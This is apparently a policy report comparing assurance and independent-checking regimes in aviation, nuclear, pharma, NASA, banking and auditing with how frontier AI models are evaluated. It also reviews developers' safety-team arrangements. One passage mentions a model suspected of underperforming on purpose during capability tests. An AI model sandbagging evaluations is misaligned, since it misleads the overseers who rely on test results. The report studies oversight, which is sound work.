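In class 1, EASA does not verify the evidence. In class 2, it typically reviews a small portion and may witness a few tests or audits. In class 3, it reviews a large amount of data and takes part in some tests and audits. In class 4, it also interprets test results in detail and takes part in many more tests and audits.

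The flight-control function in the example is critical. If it is also novel and complex, it falls in class 3 for a manufacturer with a high rating and class 4 for a newcomer. The seat-back screens of an experienced manufacturer would probably fall in class 1. Critical work can also fall in class 1 if it is familiar and simple and the applicant has a high rating. EASA limits this risk by sampling the project files of approved design organisations and by always involving itself in certain matters, such as changes to an aircraft's airworthiness limitations.

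The definitions tend to be cautious. A technology is novel if the applicant has not used it before, even if competitors know it well. Replacing a physical test with a simulation can also count as novel, as can familiar work if the company has failed to pass on its know-how internally. Requirements that call for subjective judgement usually make the work complex. If it is unclear early on whether the work is complex, the applicant should assume it is.

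EASA still uses engineering judgement and can raise or lower a class if it records its reasons. It must also update its involvement when new information appreciably changes the risk. Applicants can therefore roughly predict how much scrutiny they will face, but they cannot choose it.

### Factories, cars and nuclear plants

IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest, and engineers choose a level based on how much risk the system must remove. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank would become dangerous once every ten years without protection, and the operator will accept this only once in 50,000 years. The automatic shutdown must then fail in no more than one emergency in 5,000, which puts it in SIL 3, the level for failure rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

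Carmakers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 whose second edition appeared in 2018. It sets safety requirements at four levels, from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily people could avoid that harm. A steering fault that could kill someone during everyday driving is level D if most drivers could not control the car, and level C if nearly all could.

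Nuclear regulators use a "graded approach", in which the effort that goes into design, checking and records rises with an item's importance to safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements for nuclear power plants, revised in 2016, call for equipment to be classified by what it does, what would happen if it failed, how often operators would need it, and when and for how long they would need it after an accident. A system that shuts down the reactor therefore gets much more scrutiny than office lighting.

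These schemes also differ in who can overrule a class that is too low. A nuclear operator needs a licence, so the regulator can refuse to accept its classification. Under IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, the company or its contractors normally set the level, and a customer or regulator can insist on a higher one only if a contract or law gives it that power. ISO 26262 does require an independent review of the hazard analysis behind the level. A frontier developer could likewise adopt a detailed set of levels and still have the final say on which one applies.

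### What a general-purpose model lacks

To use a scheme like DO-178C, engineers need to know what the product is for, how it can fail and which tests count as evidence. A general-purpose model has no defined use, its possible failures are only partly listed, and there is no accepted set of test objectives for it.

An aviation software level applies to a particular function in a particular aircraft. Holloway and Graydon think the FAA's long-standing practice of approving software only as part of a specific product is sensible, because the evidence is hard to judge without knowing the details of that product. A frontier model might draft letters for one customer and help run a power station for another. If regulators classed it by its most dangerous use, nearly every frontier model might end up at the top level, but classing it by its typical use would miss the catastrophic risks that matter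 most. They could class each application separately, but that would not settle how deeply to check the model before release or cover people who conceal how they use it.

Brundage and colleagues group the risks from frontier models into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, security failures such as theft of the model, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. An auditor can use these categories to decide where to look, but they are much less precise than an aircraft engineer's list of failures. The engineer can work out what the aircraft would do if one sensor read ten degrees too high, but nobody can yet work out everything a model might do if it pursued the wrong goal.

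Aviation's test objectives are probably the hardest part to transfer to language models. Under DO-178C, a developer links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A language model has no complete list of requirements, and its behaviour comes mainly from its weights. The program that runs them is short by comparison, so a tester could come close to full statement coverage with a few varied prompts and still learn almost nothing about whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

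Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would be poor guidance in fields where software developers normally write their own requirements, because the standard relies on sound requirements from outside the software process. Frontier developers are in much the same position when they write their own safety frameworks.

Evidence from aviation suggests that a strict standard with fixed objectives can suit companies that revise their products constantly. DO-178C specifies what a developer must achieve, but not how. Umer compared two similar aerospace projects, one using short development cycles and the other completing each stage before starting the next. The first needed 76% less effort per requirement and still met the objectives for Level A. However, repeating the checks in every cycle added verification work, and two projects are not much evidence.

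### What thresholds and assurance levels can replace

Capability thresholds are one way to classify a model that has no defined use, because they depend on what the model can do. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels, for example, apply regardless of what a customer plans to do with the model. Like integrity levels, these thresholds rank products by the harm the products could cause.

An aviation engineer can classify a software function before anyone writes the software, by reasoning about what would happen if it failed, but a frontier developer usually has to test a model to find out what it can do. If the tests are too shallow, the developer may put the model in too low a class, which then seems to justify shallow testing. Passing a threshold also doesn't determine how much checking outsiders may do.

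EASA treats an applicant whose performance is unknown like one whose performance is low. A similar rule could partly solve the problem of circular reasoning. A developer would assume that a new model belongs in the higher class until thorough tests ruled this out. OpenAI already does something similar when it suspects that a model is underperforming on purpose and cannot find a way around it. Applying the rule to all new models would cost more, but developers would no longer gain from testing too little.

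Brundage and colleagues tie the AI Assurance Levels to how close a developer is to the state of the art, so nobody has to classify individual models or list every failure or use first. The levels are mainly about confidence, as are about half of the Level A objectives in aviation. But closeness to the frontier is a crude measure of possible harm. A leading company's small model may pose little danger compared with a weakly safeguarded model from a company somewhat further behind.

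Aviation also has a procedure for products that its standards do not cover. If a design is novel, its intended use is unconventional, or experience shows that unsafe conditions may develop, EASA must write "special conditions" for that product. The regulator, rather than the manufacturer, therefore fills gaps in the standards. Regulators could do the same for frontier AI, but EASA's special conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing specifications, and regulators have no agreed level of safety for frontier models.

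Instead of setting a fixed list of objectives, a regulator could ask for a safety case. Holloway and Graydon thought this was probably feasible for aviation software, and in 2018 the FAA was developing a similar optional approach. Safety cases suit a product for which nobody has a reliable checklist, but someone must decide whether the argument is convincing. Whoever accepts the safety case would therefore have much of the discretion that the DO-178C table removes.

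EASA's method for deciding how closely to involve itself looks easier to apply to frontier AI than a list of software objectives, because it does not depend on a product having a single use or on particular tests of its code. Most new frontier models would count as both novel and complex, and one close to a dangerous capability would presumably count as critical. On EASA's table, that model would be in class 3 if the developer's record had earned it a high rating, and otherwise in class 4, which brings more scrutiny. In either class, the authority would review a large amount of evidence and take part in some of the testing.

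An AI authority would still need a set of minimum requirements, since EASA's classes measure the risk that a product fails to meet existing requirements. It would also need powers like EASA's to approve designs and demand data. UK AISI and CAISI lack these powers.

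## How other industries separate quality assurance from design

Frontier developers already employ people to check their models, and some have panels or officers who review the results before a release. If those people were independent enough of the teams that build the models, the public would have less need for outside evaluators. Other industries have long practised quality assurance separation, meaning that the people who check a product do not answer to the people who design it. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Those industries' results have varied, and much has depended on whom the checkers report to and whether they can stop work.

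### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012 is a standard for checking systems, software and hardware. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association that maintains it, published the current revision. The standard distinguishes three kinds of independence:

- Technical independence means that the checkers did not build the product. They form their own view of the problem and use their own methods, and where possible their own tools.
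- Managerial independence means that the checkers choose what to examine, how and when. They can report what they find without the developer's permission.
- Financial independence means that someone outside the development team controls the checkers' budget, so a project that is running late cannot cut it.

NASA's software handbook uses the same three kinds of independence, with "cost" in place of "financial". NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) refers readers to IEEE 1012 for definitions. Jabatan Digital Negara's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government guide to hiring independent checkers, requires all three "both in reality and perceptions".

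A team can have one kind of independence without the others. The 2012 edition of IEEE 1012 describes five arrangements, from "classical", which requires strict independence of all three kinds and suits the most dangerous systems, to "embedded", in which the development organisation's own staff do the checking with minimal independence. (An embedded evaluator at an AI company is different, because an outside organisation employs them.) METR has technical independence from the developers it assesses and takes no money from them, but it has little managerial independence when the developer sets the scope and the dates. A developer's own safety team may have the opposite problem, because the company's executives set its budget even though it can look at almost anything.

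Financial independence matters most when a project is in trouble. The National Academies advise more checking when a change is large, deadlines are critical and an undiscovered error would be costly. They add that critical deadlines and tight budgets can lead managers to cut checking instead.

### Nuclear plants

In the United States, quality assurance at nuclear plants follows Appendix B, a rule first issued in 1970. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, as the rule is titled, makes the company that applies for the licence responsible for the whole programme, even if contractors carry it out. Criterion I requires quality staff to report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". They must also have the authority to identify problems,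 propose solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out.

Criterion III requires someone other than the original designer to check each design, but that person may work for the same organisation. For example, if an engineer calculates whether a pipe support would survive an earthquake, a colleague may check the result, perhaps by repeating the calculation with a simpler method. Other criteria bar inspectors from inspecting their own work and auditors from auditing areas for which they are directly responsible. The rule therefore requires checks by several people, but none of them has to come from outside the organisation.

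Several parties can stop work at a nuclear plant. The plant's documents can set "hold points", where contractors must stop until the owner's representative consents. Plants' quality programmes commonly let quality staff stop work as well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has authority over them all, can refuse a licence or shut a plant.

These rules can fail even when a company has every required position. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the coolant. The plant had been subject to Appendix B the whole time. In its own analysis, the operator blamed management's focus on production and the practice of doing the minimum to satisfy the regulator.

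Appendix B was still in force in late August 2026. Its latest amendment, on March 30, 2026, apparently extended it to plants licensed under Part 53, a new set of rules for reactors. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a voluntary alternative, Appendix T. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, Appendix T would match quality assurance effort to each component's importance to safety and, where appropriate, end NRC oversight of suppliers. The public had until August 31 to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

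As drafted, the lighter regime in Appendix T would be open only to repeat plants, whose safety systems are the same as those of the first plant of that design. The NRC's expert advisers on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards support the new rule, but in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) they suggest that the NRC reconsider this limit, because its staff had found that Appendix T covers every attribute of quality in Appendix B. With such a limit, it would be hard for a new frontier model to qualify for a similar regime, because it differs from its predecessor in ways nobody fully understands.

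### Drug makers

Drug makers must give their quality control staff more power than nuclear operators must, but they have more freedom over where to place them in the company. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires every manufacturer to have a unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also approves or rejects any procedure that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, as well as drugs that contractors make for the company. It must have adequate laboratories available for testing.

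Suppose a batch of tablets passes its strength test, but the records show that a dryer ran too hot for 20 minutes. The production manager wants to ship. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Production record review* requires the quality unit to review and approve all production records, and the unit must make sure that someone has fully investigated any error. The unit can reject the batch if it is not satisfied. The rule gives the production manager no authority to approve the batch instead.

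But the rule does not say to whom the unit reports, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines it as any person or part of the company that the company designates. A small manufacturer could give the job to one employee whose pay depends on the owner. The legal power to reject a batch does not guarantee that anyone will use it. For years, failure to write down or follow the quality unit's procedures has often been among FDA inspectors' most common findings.

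The rule was in force in August 2026. Manufacturers of medical gases, such as hospital oxygen, have had separate rules since December 2025, but *Responsibilities of quality unit* in the Code of Federal Regulations gives their quality units the same power to approve or reject.

### NASA and the Columbia accident

NASA sends software from its most important missions to a separate facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, for independent verification and validation (IV&V). The facility opened in 1993, after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger led to calls for independent checks on shuttle software. It is administratively part of the Goddard Space Flight Center, but NASA's headquarters safety office directs and funds its work, so a project that is over budget can't save money by cutting IV&V.

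NASA's verification team in Fairmont first ranks a system's functions by risk, then uses that ranking to decide what to examine. The team is managerially and financially independent. NASA justifies the expense by citing its experience with the shuttle and the International Space Station, where new methods and fresh perspectives revealed problems well into operations, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on the software. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the programme whose value is in question.

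The facility cannot stop a mission. NASA describes the facility's work as providing technical services to "customers", meaning the projects it examines. If a project manager rejects a finding, the checkers can take it to more senior officials, who may decide to accept the risk.

The loss of the shuttle Columbia showed the danger of making safety staff depend on the programme they oversee. A piece of insulating foam hit the left wing during the launch in January 2003. Engineers tried three times to get images of the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. In August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the shuttle programme controlled much of the money for its own safety work. During the flight, engineers in effect had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the programme should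 have had to show that it was safe.

The board called for an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. NASA set up such a technical authority in 2005 and soon spread the role among senior engineering, safety and medical staff at its centres. If one of them disagrees with a project manager, the dispute can go up both chains of command as far as NASA's Administrator. This lets them hold up a project, although the final decision stays inside NASA.

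### Banks

Banks use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses, and since the 2008 financial crisis regulators have pressed them to have people who didn't build the models check them. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) called this "effective challenge" and said that critics need incentives, competence and enough influence to get models changed.

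Under the 2011 guidance, validators would generally have no responsibility for the model and no stake in its approval. They would have explicit authority to challenge its developers and escalate problems, and their manager would need enough standing to get those problems fixed. The bank would reject a model if its faults were too severe to repair. A practical test of the validators' influence was whether the bank had a record of changing models because of their findings. The guidance also warned against relying on a model's users for criticism, because people are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

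JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show that a separate reporting line may not protect reviewers from pressure to finish quickly. Traders in the bank's investment office had a very large position in credit derivatives and were exceeding a risk limit. The office proposed a new model that roughly halved the estimated risk, and the bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the traders, approved it at the end of January. The model ran on spreadsheets, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. The position eventually lost more than $6 billion. The bank's own investigation found some evidence that pressure from the investment office had made the reviewers hurry and perhaps made them more willing to overlook the model's flaws.

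Regulators replaced the earlier guidance on April 17, 2026, when OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls for effective challenge by critics with expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. But it sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for not following it. It says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". It also accepts that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validation is complete, with extra controls.

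The new emphasis has some merit, because JPMorgan's reviewers sat in the right part of the organisation and still did a poor review. But outsiders can check a reporting line more easily than rigour, so a bank with weak validation may now find it easier to claim that its validation is sound. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, so a bank that uses a frontier model must decide for itself which controls to apply.

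### When the checker must come from outside

The industrial standard IEC 61508 and its counterpart for cars, ISO 26262, require the checker to be more independent of the designer as the possible harm rises. The table shows who must carry out the functional safety assessment, the main independent judgement on whether a system is safe enough. The two standards' levels do not correspond exactly.

| Level | IEC 61508 (levels 1 to 4) | ISO 26262 (levels A to D) |
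|---|---|---|
| 1 or A | Another person | No assessment required |
| 2 or B | Another person, or another department if the work is novel, complex or unfamiliar | Assessment recommended; another person if it takes place |
| 3 or C | Another department, or another organisation if the work is novel, complex or unfamiliar | Someone who does not report to the same direct superior |
| 4 or D | Another organisation | Another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release |

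Neither standard lets designers assess their own most dangerous work. Under ISO 26262, a carmaker can keep even its most critical assessments inside the company, provided that the assessor's department has its own management and resources. IEC 61508 is stricter and requires an outside organisation to assess systems at its highest level. It also requires outside assessment of a level 3 system if the design is new and complex, as most frontier models are. These requirements come from the second edition of each standard, and committees have been preparing a third edition of both.

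### How Boeing's staff made findings for the regulator

In all these arrangements, the checkers work for the company. In American aviation, some of them also act for the government. Under a practice called delegation, the FAA authorises a manufacturer's employees to determine, on the agency's behalf, whether parts of a design meet the rules. The best-known test of this practice is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes.

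For decades, the FAA appointed individual engineers at manufacturers as its representatives, and they dealt directly with FAA staff. From 2009, Boeing had an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it chose and managed the representatives itself. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, around 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

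Boeing applied in 2012 for approval of the MAX as a new version of an existing aircraft. It divided the work into certification plans, and the FAA decided which to delegate to Boeing. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated about a third of the plans, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing's representatives then reviewed test results and analyses and made findings for the FAA, which approved the aircraft in March 2017.

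### What the FAA did not see

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In the first design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. It could activate repeatedly on readings from a single sensor.

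The FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change to MCAS. But the inspector general found that Boeing did not send documents detailing it to the FAA's certification engineers, and that key engineers were unaware of it. The officials who decided how much training pilots would need were also unaware. At Boeing's request, the FAA had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA first reviewed the system in detail in January 2019, after the first crash.

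Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which investigated the crashes, found that at least four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about this test and that none told the FAA.

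A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

### Pressure on the representatives

Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives, the employees who were supposed to monitor the company on the government's behalf, in November 2016, while certification was under way. According to results the House committee later published, 39% said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that pressure changed any particular finding about MCAS.

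In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities also found signs of undue pressure on the representatives and linked the pressure to conflicting priorities. A representative might be checking work that a colleague needed that week, and both depended on Boeing's managers for their pay.

Keeping the decisions inside the FAA would not have removed the pressure entirely. The House committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. In one, the specialists wanted the MAX's rudder cables better protected against debris from a broken engine.

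### What the 2020 law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the position of the people who carry it out:

- The FAA must approve each new representative that a large manufacturer selects.
- The FAA assigns its own advisers to representatives, who can talk to FAA staff directly.
- A manufacturer that interferes with its representatives' work can face civil penalties.
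- Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical new design feature, it must review the assumptions about how pilots will respond.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that act without a pilot's command.

The law restored some of the direct contact that existed before 2009. It also addressed the MCAS failure more directly than a ban on delegation would have, because it dealt with the information the regulator receives. But Boeing still employs the representatives. An expert panel set up by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its ODA and reduced the opportunities for interference. The panel thought retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the ranking of staff for furloughs.

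The FAA has since returned some powers to Boeing. It renewed the company's ODA for three years from June 2025. Since 2019, only the FAA had issued the final safety certificates for individual new MAX aircraft, but in September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of them in alternate weeks.

### The case for delegation

Regulators delegate because they cannot do all the work themselves. In 2019, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do so. Many of those employees would have to come from the manufacturers, and their knowledge of current designs would become outdated after they left. A company engineer who has followed a system for years may also notice a problem that a visiting official would miss.

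The safety record also supports delegation. From February 2009 to January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person, while the FAA relied on company staff throughout. Better pilot training, the sharing of incident reports and other changes made flying safer over that period, so the record cannot show how much delegation contributed, only that extensive delegation is compatible with a very low accident rate. In 2020, a committee that the Secretary of Transportation appointed after the crashes concluded that the certification system was sound and recommended improving delegation rather than ending it.

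The best point made by defenders of delegation is that FAA engineers who did not know Boeing had changed the MCAS software could not have assessed it properly, whoever signed the findings. On this view, the main fault was that Boeing withheld information. That seems largely right, but delegation made the fault easier to miss. Once the FAA had delegated most of the plans, its engineers had fewer reasons to ask for the documents that should have shown the change.

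Frontier AI has no real equivalent of delegation yet, because no American authority has to approve a model before release. Boeing's representatives made findings for a regulator that could refuse to certify the aircraft, while an AI developer's safety staff make findings for their own executives.

### What AI developers publish about their safety teams

No study has compared companies that separate checking from design with otherwise similar companies that do not, so nobody can say exactly which features make the separation work. But some features recur in the rules, and others appear in reforms that followed accidents. The table compares these features with what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their own arrangements.

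| Feature | Example elsewhere | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers can refuse approval | A drug maker's quality unit | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides; a board committee can delay a release | The Responsible Scaling Officer decides together with the chief executive |
| Checkers report to someone free of cost and schedule pressure | Nuclear quality staff | Leadership appoints the advisory group | The officer is a senior executive |
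| Checkers have a separate budget | NASA's IV&V facility | None in its published framework | None in its published policy |
| Checkers can go to someone outside management | FAA representatives since 2020 | Board committee; state Attorney General | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust; state Attorney General |

OpenAI's strongest safeguard is the Safety and Security Committee of its board. In September 2024, the company said the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware preserved that power in their agreements over OpenAI's restructuring. The committee is therefore more like a drug maker's quality unit than the advisory group is. But its members are part-time directors who depend on staff to tell them about problems, and the MCAS case shows that a test result known to an engineer may not reach the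 official who needs it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has real authority, but the post has not been separate from the company's research. In October 2024, Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. He would have understood the models better than almost anyone, but a nuclear operator would struggle to satisfy Appendix B if the same person led the design work and decided whether the checks on it were adequate.

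A lack of resources has already been a problem for safety work. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control very capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Its co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI would have found it much harder to break the promise if the team had had a separate budget.

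Schedule pressure has also affected the tests themselves. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the work was stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. JPMorgan's reviewers worked under similar pressure in 2012.

Safety staff have more legal protection than they once did. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has barred developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General or federal authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Boeing's representatives might have valued such protection in 2016. However, a law against retaliation does little for someone whose manager gives them a smaller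 raise.

A developer could adopt most of the missing features without waiting for a regulator. Its board could set the safety team's budget, appoint and dismiss its head, and require that person's signature before any release. Drug makers and nuclear operators give their checkers some of these powers. A regulator can also punish those companies for overruling their checkers, and a board can't provide that protection.

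## Whether an assessor chosen and paid by the developer reports truthfully

Outside assessors don't answer to a developer's managers, so they avoid some of the pressure that Boeing's representatives faced. But a developer that chooses and pays its assessor can hire a different one next time if it dislikes the report. Defenders of this arrangement reply that assessors need a reputation for honesty, because nobody would trust their reports without one. The best evidence on whether this need is enough to keep assessors honest comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

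### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to file a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules bar an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, limit each team to 15 plants a year, and let the regulator strike off auditors whose reports prove inaccurate.

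Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants that disclosed the price of their audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly $480. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

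The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Random selection put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
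3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that this could happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

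### What auditors reported and what plants emitted

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract the regulator's attention.

| Measure | Plant hired its own auditor | Plant had an assigned auditor |
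|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in audits compared with repeat checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The last row measures false findings of compliance, which fell by about 80% under the new rules. But auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit more often than the repeat readings were, so the auditors had not become completely honest.

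Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. The improvement therefore came from the same firms responding to different incentives, not from more honest firms joining the scheme.

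Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The overall estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues had evidence that those readings were genuine.

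The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the worst polluters made nearly all the reductions. They also risked the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a severe penalty was likely. A frontier developer might likewise ignore an honest report if it faced no penalty for a bad result.

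### Why the experiment cannot identify the change that worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination of the four changes would have required splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, which would have been too small for reliable estimates.

They also expected the changes to depend on one another. Without repeat checks, auditors could have kept the extra pay or passed some of it back to the plant. Repeat checks would have been less effective if plants had still chosen their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still have won business. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of measuring would still have had a reason to invent the figures.

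The evidence on two of the changes, accuracy pay and repeat checks, is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. This suggests the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately, and something else might have changed at the same time. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a repeat check.

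Most AI evaluators work under at most one of these changes. If a developer stops paying its assessor but still chooses it, and nobody repeats the assessor's work, the experiment gives little reason to expect much improvement. Duflo and colleagues doubted that central payment would work unless auditors were also assigned to plants, because plants could otherwise still shop for a favourable auditor.

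The comparison with AI has limits. Gujarat's auditors measured known pollutants with standard methods and compared the results with a numerical limit. A second team could repeat the measurements within days, so the regulator could check each reading and pay auditors for accuracy. AI evaluators have no such shared measure for most dangerous behaviour, so two honest teams could reach different conclusions. Narrower tasks, such as rerunning a fixed set of questions or checking a sign-off date, would be easier to repeat. Gujarat's audit market was also working particularly badly, so its rate of false reporting is weak evidence of how often AI evaluators mislead anyone.

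### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit rating agencies are a closer comparison, because they judge complex risks. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival S&P continued to charge investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

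Later evidence on credit ratings also suggests that an agency's business interests can bias its ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt before the financial crisis. The agency's internal surveillance team assessed the bundles more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades.

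The evidence on company accounts is more mixed. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, examined American companies in financial distress and found no sign that auditors who earned more from a client were less willing to warn that it might fail. They thought this was probably because auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations more than losing a client.

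A company may also influence the result by choosing its auditor. In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, Lennox (2000) estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditors. If so, an auditor's honesty may do little to prevent an undeserved favourable opinion when the client can find a more lenient auditor.

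Reputation does give auditors some reason to report truthfully. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) examines an accounting scandal at a German client of KPMG. The share prices of KPMG's other German clients fell as the scandal developed, and more clients than usual left the firm. Investors in Germany could rarely sue auditors at the time, so fear of lawsuits probably does not explain this. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

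Liability can also make assessors more careful, but it may make them too cautious. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier to sue American rating agencies. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* that the agencies then gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, without becoming more accurate overall. An AI evaluator that feared lawsuits might similarly call every model dangerous, which would make its warnings less useful.

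*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, as a warning about financial dependence. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts, and Andersen collapsed soon afterwards. Andersen had approved the accounts despite having a great deal of reputation to lose, though one scandal can't show how often fees influence auditors.

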